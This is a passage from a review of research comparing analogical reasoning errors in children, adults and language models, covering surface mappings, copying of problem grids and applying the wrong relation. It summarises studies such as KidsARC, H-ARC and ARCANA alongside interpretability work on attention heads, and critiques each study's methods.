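In these studies the researchers supplied the lures. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* that people produce many loosely related answers when they have to think of one themselves. They took 846 four-term word problems (A is to B as C is to D) for which an earlier team had collected 26,265 human answers, and had six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, answer each problem 40 times. They then had 390 people rate, on a seven-point scale, how closely the relation between C and D matched the one between A and B.

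Raters scored the answers of five of the six models higher than those of people, by an average of 0.08 to 0.18 points. This small advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answer to each problem. The most common answer made up 64% of human responses but 85% of model responses, so people's less common, weaker answers lowered their average. Part of the contrast is artificial, because the settings used for the open models excluded their least likely words.

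Were the weaker answers surface mappings? To find out, Liu and colleagues used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. One rule for predicting answers ignores A and B and looks for words close to C. Another, called the parallelogram model, applies the difference between A and B to C:

D = B − A + C

The rule based on closeness to C was better at predicting the full range of answers from both people and models, but it did not explain which answers raters preferred. When a model's answers were closer to C than people's were, the model's advantage over people in the ratings was smaller. Agreement with the parallelogram model was associated with higher ratings.

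An answer's closeness to C can't show that it is a surface mapping, because most good answers are also close to C. "Queen" is the female counterpart of "king", for example, but the two words also have much else in common. Frequent answers close to C are therefore not enough to conclude that people and models usually answer by association.

Some unexpected answers are defensible. For "diary is to person as biography is to ?", people tended to answer "author", while models tended to answer "subject". Both answers fit because the person who writes a diary is also its subject.

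### Association in language models

Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, asked whether models get their correct answers by association. The problems came from a Dutch learning platform, where 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 had worked on 872 of them. All five options for each problem were associated with C. The eight models, all now old, did at least as well as the children, and some came close to adults.

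The researchers then removed A and B from the prompt and left only C, a control that Goswami and Brown had used with children. No analogy remained to solve, but the models still answered most of the problems correctly. Association would therefore have been enough for most of their correct answers. This doesn't show that the models relied on association when they could see A and B, and Johnson and colleagues conclude that association can't fully account for the models' lead over children.

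The models' errors were much more like one another's than like the children's, which suggests that the models weren't associating in the way children do. Both groups could still have relied on association, because a model that has learned only from text may associate different things with "chicken" than a child does.

Surface mapping can also affect analogies between whole situations. In *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025) gave two stories to 199 business students and to GPT-4 as of September 2024. In one story, a doctor destroys a tumor with several weak beams of radiation that meet at the tumor. In the other, sailors believe that dolphins push drowning people to safety, because nobody hears from the people they pushed the other way.

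Each participant then had to solve one of two business problems. In one, a factory needs more supplies than either the roads or the railway can carry alone, and the solution is to split the load, as the doctor did. In the other, a training program succeeds in a pilot that participants are free to quit, then fails when the company makes it compulsory. The company had heard only from the people who finished the pilot, just as the sailors' accounts came only from those who survived.

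After a hint that one of the stories could help, GPT-4 always claimed to use the right story, but it also claimed to use the wrong one in 29 of 30 cases. People did so in only 12 of 92 cases, though they failed to use the right story in 62. Most of GPT-4's false matches rested on surface features. For instance, it drew on the dolphins to suggest that the factory move goods by underwater drone. People more often transferred a causal pattern that didn't fit the problem.

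The contrast is less clear in the published version of the study, *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, which covers eight models. On the training problem, surface features accounted for up to 80% of the false matches made by people and by most models that answer without reasoning first. But for models that do reason first, such as o3-mini, at least half of the false matches rested on causal arguments that were coherent but wrong.

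One reason for caution is that the hint invites the solver to use a story, so a model may take it as an instruction and force a match. Another is that the coding seems unstable. In the earlier version, GPT-4 compared one-size-fits-all radiation to one training program for everybody, and the researchers classed this answer as a surface error. In the published version, they use almost the same argument as their standard example of a structural error.

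### Objects against relations in pictures

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) presents a cleaner test for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The test sets appearance directly against relation and leaves little room for judgment in the scoring. In this version of relational match-to-sample, the model is given two sample images, told that each is an "XXX", and asked which of two new images is also an XXX.

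Suppose both samples show three objects in a row, sized small, large, small. Of the two new images, the relational match repeats this pattern with different objects, and the object match reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern.

Formally, an object is a triple o = (c, s, h) of a color, a size and a shape, with three possible values for each. A sample is a row of n objects, x = (o₁, …, oₙ), that all have the same shape. The function "pat" reduces a sequence to its pattern of repetition, so that pat(small, large, small) = ABA. The relation in an image is its pair of color and size patterns:

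R(x) = (pat(c₁, …, cₙ), pat(s₁, …, sₙ))

A row of three can have any of five patterns (AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB and ABC) in color and any of the same five in size, which gives 25 relations. The samples in a trial share one relation, R*, but have different shapes and different assignments of colors and sizes.

A new image y is a relational match if R(y) = R* and its shape and, where possible, its colors and sizes occur in none of the samples. It is an object match if R(y) ≠ R*, every object in it occurs in one of the samples, and it mixes the shapes of at least two samples.

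The score is the percentage of trials on which a model picks the relational match. A model that chose only by relations would score 100%, and one that chose only by objects would score 0%. Each model completed 729 trials twice, once with the options in each order, so always choosing the first option would score 50%, the same as guessing. In the table, the numbers in the open models' names give their approximate size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

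| Model | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74.3% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 49.5% | 46.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.9% | 51.7% |
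| InternVL3-14B | 54.1% | 90.6% |
| InternVL3-38B | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3% | 85.3% |

Larger models chose the relational match more often, and Minegishi and colleagues compare this to the relational shift in children. The comparison works best for Gemma-4, whose smallest version favored the object match and whose largest always chose the relational one. The smallest Qwen3.5 and InternVL3 models had no preference. As InternVL3 models got larger, they went from chance to favoring objects and then to favoring relations, so matching by appearance also emerged with size.

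The design accidentally meant that a model could succeed by picking the more uniform image, because each sample and each relational match has a single shape, while the object match mixes shapes. The researchers rebuilt the object matches with a single shape and retested six models. No model's score changed by more than two points, but all six had originally scored at least 89%, so the retest doesn't show whether the weaker models used this shortcut.

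Models that weren't already near 100% generally scored higher when each image contained more objects. As the number rose from 2 to 20, InternVL3-14B went from 10% to 83% and Gemma-4-E4B from 53% to 80%. A longer row makes the pattern more obvious and each object less distinctive. Scores didn't always rise steadily. GPT-5.4-mini scored about 48% with two objects, 23% with three and 67% with twenty.

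Random variation in the objects' colors and sizes had the opposite effect. At the strongest setting, Gemma-4-26B fell from about 100% to 92%, Gemma-4-E4B from 75% to 50%, and InternVL3-8B from 25% to 10%. This left Gemma-4-E4B with no preference and InternVL3-8B with a stronger preference for objects. The variation was meant to keep every object recognizably red, green or blue, but at the higher settings the colors became visibly ambiguous, so some of the models' difficulty may have been in seeing the pattern at all.

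The perfect scores also depend on which relation the models had to match. In a harder set of trials, the samples shared only the number of objects. For example, if the samples were three red squares and three blue triangles, the relational match was three green circles and the object match was five red squares. GPT-5.4 dropped to 82.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 to 93%, and Gemma-4-26B to 57%, which is little better than chance.

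### Error or preference?

The instructions don't define an XXX, so Minegishi and colleagues treat the score as a measure of bias rather than accuracy, as psychologists do with this task. New words often name kinds of objects, so it isn't absurd to apply one to a picture that contains the same objects as before. By contrast, the instructions for Kucwaj and colleagues' four-term problems warned that several pictures might seem to go with C and asked for the one related to C as B was to A, so choosing the gas burner was plainly an error.

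A model could score low on the XXX task because it finds both matches and prefers the objects, or because it never finds the relation. With a chain-of-thought prompt, which told models to think step by step but didn't hint at which kind of match was wanted, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 42.5% to 99.9%. The model can evidently find the relation, and it has no fixed preference for objects, since it takes XXX to mean the relation once it has written the relation down.

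When Haiku answers directly, it may find the relation and choose another match anyway, or it may be unable to find the relation without writing. Asking for the image with the same pattern, while still forbidding written reasoning, would distinguish the two. Haiku's low score should rise sharply if it reflects a preference, but change little if the model can't find the relation without writing.

### What happens between the layers

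To see how the choice arises, Minegishi and colleagues recorded the model's activity at the last token of each of the four images in each layer. For every pair of images, they computed the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They compared the results with two target matrices, which show the similarities expected if the model groups the images by relation or by objects. Because the matrices are symmetrical and every image is identical to itself, only six values in each need comparing.

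| Pair of images | Relational target | Object target |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 1, sample 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample 1, relational match | 1 | 0 |
| Sample 2, relational match | 1 | 0 |
| Sample 1, object match | 0 | 1 |
| Sample 2, object match | 0 | 1 |
| Relational match, object match | 0 | 0 |

A layer's relational score is the correlation between its six similarities and the relational target, and its object score is their correlation with the object target. In Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, the object score was higher in the early layers. The relational score overtook it about 45% of the way through the smaller model and 30% of the way through the larger one. So both models group images by appearance at first, even though they usually end up choosing by relation.

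In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the object score stayed high in every layer and the relational score stayed negative. If this grouping determined the answer, the model should have picked the object match nearly every time, but it scored 50%. So how a model groups the images internally is not enough to predict its choice. The two scores also tend to move in opposite directions because their targets correlate at −0.5.

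To get causal evidence, the researchers used activation patching in Gemma-4-26B. They ran a trial twice, first with the relational match as Image A and then with it as Image B. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the second run into the first, and measured how far the model's answer moved from A toward B. Most heads made almost no difference. The head with the largest effect in favor of the relational match was close to the end of the network, and the one with the largest effect in favor of the object match was nearer the middle. In five other models, too, a few heads accounted for most of the relational effect, and the strongest was always in the second half of the network.

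Minegishi and colleagues interpret these results as two competing circuits, an early one for objects and a late one for relations. But the two runs differed only in which letter was correct, so a head near the output might represent the relation or just pass on the correct letter. Patching between trials with different relations but the same correct letter could separate these possibilities.

Another of their experiments raises a similar doubt. They switched off the three strongest relational heads in Gemma-4-26B, and its score on 60 direct answers fell from 100% to 50%. If an object circuit had been competing with those heads, it should then have determined the answers, and the score should have dropped well below 50%. Instead the model was left with no preference. Its object circuit may be weak, but the result fits equally well with the heads passing on the result of a comparison made elsewhere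 in the model.

There is some evidence that the heads do more than choose between letters. In ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the solver infers from a few examples how to transform a colored grid, and the answer is a whole grid rather than a letter. In both Gemma-4-26B and Gemma-4-31B, switching off the three strongest relational heads reduced the proportion of correctly colored cells more than switching off three random heads did. However, these heads might matter for almost any task, and the researchers didn't repeat the comparison on a task that requires no relations. The proportion of correct cells also includes cells that a model merely copied from the input.

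### Why chain of thought restores the answer

When Gemma-4-26B reasoned in writing before it answered, it scored 100% even with its three strongest relational heads switched off.

The likely reason is that writing turns a comparison between images into a comparison between descriptions. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the first sample showed three red circles in a row, the second showed three blue triangles, and both had three identical shapes. The model can then check each option against that description, possibly using other heads. Minegishi and colleagues have not traced this second route, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

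The recovery makes surface mappings harder to diagnose. A model that picks the object match in a direct answer may still be able to represent the relation by writing it out. Picking the relational match after a chain of thought also doesn't show that a model can do so directly. The intact and damaged Gemma would have had the same perfect score if they had been tested only with written reasoning. Written reasoning may also partly explain why the reasoning models in the strategy study made fewer surface matches, though those models differ from the others in other ways too.

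## Copying part of the problem instead of transforming it

The most obvious form of source perseveration is an exact copy. The solver is asked to change a grid in the way an example shows, but returns one of the grids already in the problem. A partial copy, which keeps some of a given grid and changes the rest, is harder to recognize because a solver who applies only half of the right change also leaves part of the grid unchanged.

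A solver may produce a whole copy because it searched for a relation and failed to find one, or because it copies so readily that the relation never affects the answer. The absence of the relation from a whole copy therefore doesn't show that the solver never found it.

### How children outgrow copying

In *Learning to solve figural matrix analogies*, Stevenson and Hickendorff (2018) gave 388 Dutch children aged 4 to 10 a set of two-by-two picture matrices. In one, two small blue elephants become a single yellow one facing the other way, and the child has to make the same changes to two blue horses. The children answered by dragging animals into the empty box, so a child who copied part of the problem had to build the copy.

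A program compared each answer with the correct one on six features, such as color and size. It labeled an answer partly correct if one or two features were wrong, and a duplicate if the answer matched the picture beside or above the empty box. Answers that fit both descriptions counted as duplicates. This rule overstates copying somewhat, because the easiest problems involved only two changes, and the program would label the answer of a child who overlooked them a duplicate.

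The researchers used a statistical method to group children by their pattern of answers and found five groups. Children in one group copied on almost every problem. That group contained 24% of the children at first, mostly from the two youngest grades, but only 6% after two training sessions. Of the original copiers, 13% were still copying and 73% had moved to groups that gave mostly correct or partly correct answers. Telling children only whether they were right worked about as well as giving them hints about the relations. All the children received some training, so the study can't separate the effect of training from that of practice.

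*Do Large Language Models Solve ARC Visual Analogies Like People Do?* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2024) summarizes how children's answers usually change with age. Young children mostly copy part of the problem or give idiosyncratic answers. Partly correct answers appear between about ages six and eight, or earlier with training, and copying then fades.

Children may stop copying before they can solve the problems. In *A microgenetic/cross-sectional study of matrix completion*, Siegler and Svetina (2002) studied 135 Slovenian children and followed six-year-olds over seven sessions. The children's errors became more varied shortly before they discovered the correct strategy, which they soon used most of the time. The changes over those sessions closely resembled the changes between ages six and seven.

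Siegler and Svetina attributed copying to difficulty taking in the relations. Chen, Honomichl and colleagues (2016), in *Aiming to Complete the Matrix*, found some support for this when they tracked the eye movements of 69 children aged five to eight. The younger children were less likely to look along a whole row or column. In a second experiment, feedback that highlighted the relations improved five- and six-year-olds' scores. However, these results concern failure in general rather than copying in particular.

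Thibaut and French's explanation for surface mappings could also explain copying. A child who is still looking for something that goes with C might settle on another C. Failure to resist a tempting option is a less likely cause, at least in Stevenson and Hickendorff's study, where children had no options to choose from.

### The KidsARC study

Opiełka and colleagues tested whether language models make the same errors as young children. They wrote two sets of eight problems based on ARC, with only one example pair per problem, giving each the form "A is to B as C is to ?". KidsARC-Simple, for children aged four to eight, uses three-by-three grids and ideas such as color and position. KidsARC-Concept, for older children and adults, uses five-by-five grids and ideas such as inside and outside.

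Visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam solved the problems on tablets. The researchers also tested 40 open models and three from OpenAI (GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Vision), giving them the grids as digits that stood for colors. All of these models date from early 2024 or before, so the results are now out of date. After excluding people and models that left more than two problems unanswered, the researchers had 144 people and 26 models for the Simple set, and 88 people and 20 models for the Concept set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

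| Group | KidsARC-Simple | KidsARC-Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 3–5 | 17.2 | not tested |
| Ages 6–8 | 49.8 | 56.2 |
| Ages 9–11 | 73.9 | 74.0 |
| Ages 12 and over | 80.4 | 64.8 |
| Models | 33.2 | 11.9 |

On the Simple set, the average model did better than the youngest children and worse than everyone else. Oddly, the oldest group's scores dipped on the Concept set. The room was noisy, and some parents helped their children, which may have raised the younger groups' scores.

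Two raters sorted the wrong answers into four codes without knowing which came from people. They initially agreed on 75% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. The made-up problem below illustrates the codes. Black is 0, orange is 2, teal is 4 and purple is 6, and slashes separate the rows. In the example pair, the colored cell moves to the opposite side.

| Grid | Contents | Explanation |
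|---|---|---|
| A | 2 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | orange cell at top left |
| B | 0 0 2 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | orange cell at top right |
| C | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 4 0 0 | teal cell at bottom left |
| Correct answer | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 4 | teal cell at bottom right |
| Copy error | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 4 0 0 | C unchanged |
| Matrix error | 2 0 2 / 0 0 0 / 4 0 0 | A, B and C laid on top of one another |
| Concept error | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 2 | right place, wrong color |
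| Other error | 0 0 0 / 0 6 0 / 0 0 0 | no clear link to the problem |

The matrix error in the table is an overlay, which Opiełka and colleagues write as

D = A ∨ B ∨ C

where ∨ means "or": a cell in the answer is colored if it is colored in A, B or C. An overlay is a form of source perseveration, because every colored cell comes unchanged from the problem. Other matrix errors are not. For example, some models subtracted one color code from another, so that purple minus teal gave orange (6 − 4 = 2).

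A concept error is a relational substitution in which the solver gets part of the relation right. The example in the table also copies the color orange from the source, so a rater could reasonably have called it a partial copy. The researchers allowed for partial copies, but 76% of the answers they coded as copies were exact.

Copying was the most common error in children up to age eight and declined quickly after that. Models mostly made copy, matrix and "other" errors. On two of the Simple problems, models most often answered with a copy of C, which was also the second most frequent answer among people. Models rarely made the concept errors that were common in people, but they made more matrix errors than people did on the Concept set.

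Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the models fell back on copying, as young children do, and failed to grasp the concepts. But individual models differed greatly from the average. Those that mainly copied or combined the grids had the lowest scores, and the OpenAI models, which were among the best, rarely copied.

The matrix errors may also be partly due to the digits, which can suggest arithmetic. The researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation, because GPT-4 Vision made many matrix errors even when given pictures of the grids. However, it was given the digits too, because it had done worse with pictures alone. Its errors therefore don't show that models would combine grids if there were no digits.

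Two of the Concept problems turned out to have two valid solutions, one based on the idea of inside and outside and the other on deleting certain rows or columns. Because both answers were correct, the choice between them showed which relation a solver had used. People gave the inside-outside answer in 115 of their 141 correct responses (82%), and models gave it in one of seven (14%).

Seven answers is a small sample, but the gap is probably not due to chance. If each answer had an 82% chance of being conceptual, at most one of the seven would be conceptual less than once in a thousand tries. That calculation assumes the answers are independent, but models often share training data or are versions of one another. The comparison also rests on just two problems.

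### Copying in adults and newer models

Adults also copy when the problems are hard enough. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from 1,729 adults to the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Copies made up 10.0% of errors on the easier half and 9.2% on the harder half. Most of the copies reproduced the test input, the grid that the solver has to transform, which corresponds to C.

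Some of these people had probably given up. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) report in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that some adults who gave up on similar puzzles copied the input grid or left the answer blank. The H-ARC participants also had a button that copied the test input into the answer grid, so copying was the easiest way to give up.

The two AI systems in the H-ARC comparison copied less than people did, although they solved fewer puzzles. Copies made up 3.5% of the errors of a system built on GPT-4o and 1.6% of those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The GPT-4o system wrote thousands of candidate programs per puzzle and took a vote among them, so its final answers are weak evidence of what GPT-4o would have answered directly. Claude, which had no such help, solved only about a fifth of its puzzles but rarely copied, so a model can be bad at these problems without copying.

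The best figures for more recent models come from *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to study errors that reflect a mistaken rule, so they first counted and removed the copies. They tested two open models that reason in writing before they answer, and ran one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, at three levels of reasoning effort. The last two columns of the table give copies as a percentage of wrong answers that contained a valid grid.

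| Model and reasoning effort | Accuracy | Copies of the test input | Copies of an example grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25% | 11.6% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 3.2% | 2.8% |

The first three rows come from the same network, so what the model has learned can't explain the difference between them. With more reasoning, copies of the test input fell from 8.5% of all its answers to 0.3%. Some of the drop may be misleading, because more than a third of the failures at high effort contained no usable grid, and a model that runs out of space while still reasoning can't submit a copy.

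These percentages count every wrong answer, including repeats. For people, the same researchers counted each distinct wrong grid once, and 7.9% of those grids were copies of the test input. Counted the same way, GPT-OSS-120B copied less than people even at low effort (5.3%). The comparison is rough because the human figure also covers the harder half of the puzzles and includes second and third attempts. The strongest current models solve nearly all of these puzzles, which leaves few errors to examine.

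### Why a language model might copy

Some parts of a language model learn to copy during ordinary training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads, called induction heads, that continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again. These heads work even on random tokens, so the sequence doesn't have to mean anything.

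*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates this with the sequence A B C A B, where the model has to predict the next token. A head in an early layer adds information to C's numbers showing that the previous token was B. At the second B, a head in a later layer uses that information to locate C and raises the probability that C comes next. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because nothing in C's numbers connects it to B without the first step.

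In small models, switching off induction heads damages the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, and that ability improves sharply at the point in training when the heads appear. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models. A model may therefore copy because copying is part of how it learns from a prompt, rather than because it tried something else and failed.

Models can also copy meanings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy a word's meaning, which matter for tasks such as translation. In the problem "dog is to doghouse as chicken is to ?", the meaning-copying heads could in principle produce "kennel". This answer would be source perseveration, but a scorer looking for exact copies would miss it.

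Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, studied copying errors, which are wrong answers that repeat an answer from the prompt's examples. Suppose a prompt pairs "New York" with 2 and "Lyon" with 1, then gives "Florida". The numbers are vowel counts, so the correct answer is 3, and a model that answers 1 or 2 has made a copying error. Copying errors made up most of the errors by three small models, including GPT-2, on three simple tasks, such as turning singular nouns into plurals.

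Neither account fully explains the copies in grid puzzles. The prompt LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues used labels each example grid "input" or "output" and ends with the label "output". An induction head that matched this label would point to an earlier output, which corresponds to B. The errors Ali and colleagues counted are also copies of example outputs. Yet GPT-OSS-120B at low effort copied the test input more than twice as often as all the example grids together. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted near-copies of the test input but only exact copies of the example grids.

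One possible reason models copy the input is that many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles change only a few cells. A model could learn from the examples that most of the input reappears in the output, then reproduce the input without making the change. Its answer would match the input exactly, even though it had learned part of the rule.

### Fallback or habit?

Copying may be a fallback that the solver uses after looking for a relation and failing to find one, or a habit that makes the solver copy before trying a relation it could have used. These explanations predict different results when the problems get harder, when the solver can't copy, and when the solver has to state the rule.

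If copying is a fallback, it should become more common as problems get harder. In Stevenson and Hickendorff's study, children who were partway to solving the matrices gave more copies and idiosyncratic answers on difficult problems. Children in the copying group copied on easy and difficult problems alike. That looks like a habit, but these children solved hardly any problems, so even the easy ones may have been too hard for them. GPT-OSS-120B copied less when it reasoned more, which fits both accounts, since longer reasoning could find more relations or override a quick tendency to copy.

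A more direct test is to prevent copying and see which answer replaces it. The correct answer should appear if copying had pre-empted the relation, whereas another error should appear if copying was a fallback. Most H-ARC participants had three attempts and could not submit the same wrong grid twice, so their second attempts after a copy could provide this evidence for adults.

Ali and colleagues did something similar inside models. They used the vowel-counting task to identify the neurons (individual units within a layer) that did most to shift the model from the correct answer toward the answers in the prompt, then disabled those neurons and tested the models on other tasks. With one example in the prompt, a small model called OPT-350M improved from 24% to 51% accuracy at capitalizing letters. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons left its accuracy at 23%. The model must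 therefore have been able to find the relation in many of the cases it had been getting wrong.

When Ali and colleagues disabled the copying neurons in two models, the models' task vectors also produced more correct answers. A task vector is a piece of internal activity that a model forms while reading examples. Inserting it into a run without examples can make the model perform the task. The improvement suggests that copying may interfere with how the model represents the relation, in addition to overriding the relation when the model answers.

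This is the best evidence for pre-emption, but the models are small and several years old, and the effect varied. On antonyms, OPT-350M gained only nine percentage points with one example, and Bloom-560M gained four.

Researchers can also ask for the rule along with the answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) required o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to describe the transformation in words and produce the output grid. If a model stated the correct rule but copied the grid, that would show it had found the relation and copied anyway. A missing or wrong rule would better fit the explanation that the model copied as a fallback because it hadn't found the relation. However, asking for a rule may itself reduce copying, because it makes the model look for one. A fair test would compare how often the same model copies with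 and without the request.

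## Applying the wrong relation or only part of it

Relational substitution is the most informative of the three errors because it is hard to make without computing some relation, whereas a solver can answer "egg" or copy a grid without working out how anything in the problem is related. Relational substitution is also the hardest to recognize, because almost any wrong answer follows from some rule.

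The error takes three forms. The solver may apply a rule that conflicts with the source. They may apply only one rule when the problem requires several. Or they may apply a rule that fits everything in the source but isn't the one the tester intended. In this made-up matrix, each form leads to a different answer.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1A | 1B | 2C |
| Row 2 | 3B | 3C | 6A |
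| Row 3 | 4C | 3A | ? |

The intended rules are that the third number is the sum of the first two, and that each row contains A, B and C once. The correct answer is 7B.

| Answer | Form | How the solver gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | Wrong rule | continues the countdown from 4 to 3, although rows 1 and 2 contain no countdown |
| 7A | One rule out of several | adds the numbers but repeats the letter next to the blank |
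| 8B | Valid but unintended rule | doubles the first number, which also works in rows 1 and 2 |

The tester made 8B possible by starting both complete rows with two equal numbers. Changing row 1 to 1A 4B 5C would rule out 8B.

Even here the labels aren't certain, since someone who meant to add 4 and 3 but miscounted could also answer 8B. A single answer, right or wrong, also can't show that the relation used to produce it is abstract.

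### Near misses in people

Chuderski and Kroczek (2021), in *Why People Err on Multiple-choice Analogical Reasoning Tests*, built a test in which every problem offered partly correct answers. They analyzed the results of 265 adults, who each attempted 18 geometric problems of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" A and B contained the same four shapes, but two, three or four of them changed from A to B in shading, outline thickness, rotation or some combination of these. The solver had to apply the same changes to four new shapes in C.

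Of the five wrong options, one left out a single change, one got a single change wrong, and the other three contained only two correct changes, only one, or none. The researchers scored each option by its relational match, the share of the required changes it contained, with an extra deduction for a wrong change. In a typical problem with six changes, the option that left one out scored 84% and the option with only one correct change scored 17%.

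People chose the two near misses in 56% of their errors, compared with the 40% expected from guessing among the wrong options. Across the five types of wrong option, the share of errors rose almost linearly with relational match (r = 0.97). If people had been matching by appearance, they should have preferred the options most like C, which contained the fewest changes. They also took longer to choose options closer to the correct answer, as you would expect if they had worked through most of the changes and stopped before finishing.

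That correlation is based on only five data points. The researchers also excluded 28 people, some for rapid guessing and others for choosing an exact copy of C on most problems. They reasoned that the second group had misunderstood the instructions, but some of them may have copied C for the same reasons children do.

People with larger working memory made fewer errors overall (r = 0.48 with accuracy), but their errors had a higher relational match (r = 0.39). Those about two standard deviations above the average chose wrong options with about two-thirds of the required changes, compared with less than half for those equally far below it. Someone picking wrong options at random would average about 42%, so the errors of people with the smallest working memory are hard to distinguish from guesses. The evidence that errors reflect partly completed analogies is therefore much stronger for people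 who usually do well.

### Slips after the right rule

A near miss can also come from a solver who found the whole rule but made a mistake applying it. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) counted such slips separately. They wrote 200 grid puzzles whose rules imitate real things, such as ice that melts when it touches hot water. Eighty undergraduates gave 1,659 answers, and four language models from late 2025 answered each puzzle 12 times. One of the researchers judged all the answers and labeled a wrong answer a slip if it followed the intended rule except for one or two stray cells or blocks.

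The first two columns of figures in the table are percentages of all answers. In the last column, every correct answer and every slip counts as a case in which the solver had the right rule.

| Solver | Exactly correct | Slips | Slips as a share of wrong answers | Slips as a share of answers with the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.4 | 10.6 | 25% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | 17.0 | 1.8 | 2% | 10% |
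| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.6 | 4.6 | 5% | 35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1% | 23% |

A quarter of people's wrong answers were slips, compared with 5% or less of each model's, so counting every near miss as a relational substitution would misjudge people more than models. The models seldom found the rule, but when they did, three of the four slipped more often than people.

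People's slips also looked different from the models'. People drew a falling object in the water but forgot to erase it from the air, or moved a fish and left its tail one cell out of place. Gemini shifted the upper part of a tower of cups one column to the right, which splits the tower in a way a person would probably notice. In a grid written as digits, the same mistake takes only one extra zero in each shifted row. This contrast is tentative, because Chen and colleagues illustrate the models' slips with only two examples.

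Deciding what counts as a slip also takes judgment. A solver who leaves the falling object in the air may have forgotten to erase it, or may have learned that the object appears in the water but not that it leaves its old position. The second case is a relational substitution, because the solver has learned only one of the two rules. There was only one judge, so it is unknown how often other people would have classified the errors differently.

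### Rules that ignore the complete rows

*Towards Learning to Reason* tested whether models' wrong answers on matrices follow from a rule inferred from the last row or two. It tested GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, so the results describe older models. Each of the 500 matrices gave the shape, size and color of its figures as numbers. With the best prompts, both models almost always predicted the right number under the constant, progression and distribution-of-3 rules. Under arithmetic rules, which add or subtract the earlier numbers in a row, GPT-4 was right 74% of the time and Llama-3 45%.

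The researchers suspected that the models were neglecting the complete rows. If x and y are the two numbers in the last row and z is the model's wrong answer, they counted the error as explained if it fit any of these patterns:

- **Constant:** x = y, and z = y.
- **Progression:** z = y + (y − x).
- **Short constant:** z = y, whatever x is.
- **Short distribution-of-3:** x, y and z all appear in the row above.

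These patterns matched 32 of GPT-4's 68 errors (47%) and 57 of Llama-3's 142 (40%). The researchers conclude that the matching errors may come from what they call relational reasoning, by which they mean using relations within the last row or two instead of carrying over the relation from the complete rows.

One of their matrices shows why a wrong answer that matches an error pattern is weak evidence that the model followed that pattern. The rows are (8, 2, 6), (1, 0, 1) and (8, 7, blank), and the correct answer, by subtraction, is 1. An answer of 6 fits a progression (8, 7, 6), but the first row also begins with 8 and ends with 6, so a model could have reached 6 by relying too heavily on that row. An answer of 7 fits the short constant, which only copies the 7 before the blank. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other digits, 22% would match one of these two patterns by chance.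 The researchers don't report a chance rate for the whole test.

The estimate therefore includes copies and lucky matches but leaves out other wrong relations, such as adding where the matrix requires subtraction. The true share of relational substitutions could be higher or lower.

### Relations between words or between symbols

A solver may also use a relation from the wrong part of the problem. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, gave people and language models problems that pair words with symbols. In one, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver has to find the symbols for "oval". A rectangle is a stretched square and an oval is a stretched circle, so the answer is c c. But the symbols alone suggest the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show that the solver used the words.

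The researchers therefore removed the words in one version of the problem and used unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace", in another. A solver who does worse with unrelated words than with none is evidently trying to use their meanings, even when ignoring them would be simpler.

A harder version makes the words necessary:

| Word | Symbols |
|---|---|
| pants | H # H |
| glove | X # X |
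| torso | V |
| foot | Z |
| head | M |
| shirt | V # V |
| hat | ? |

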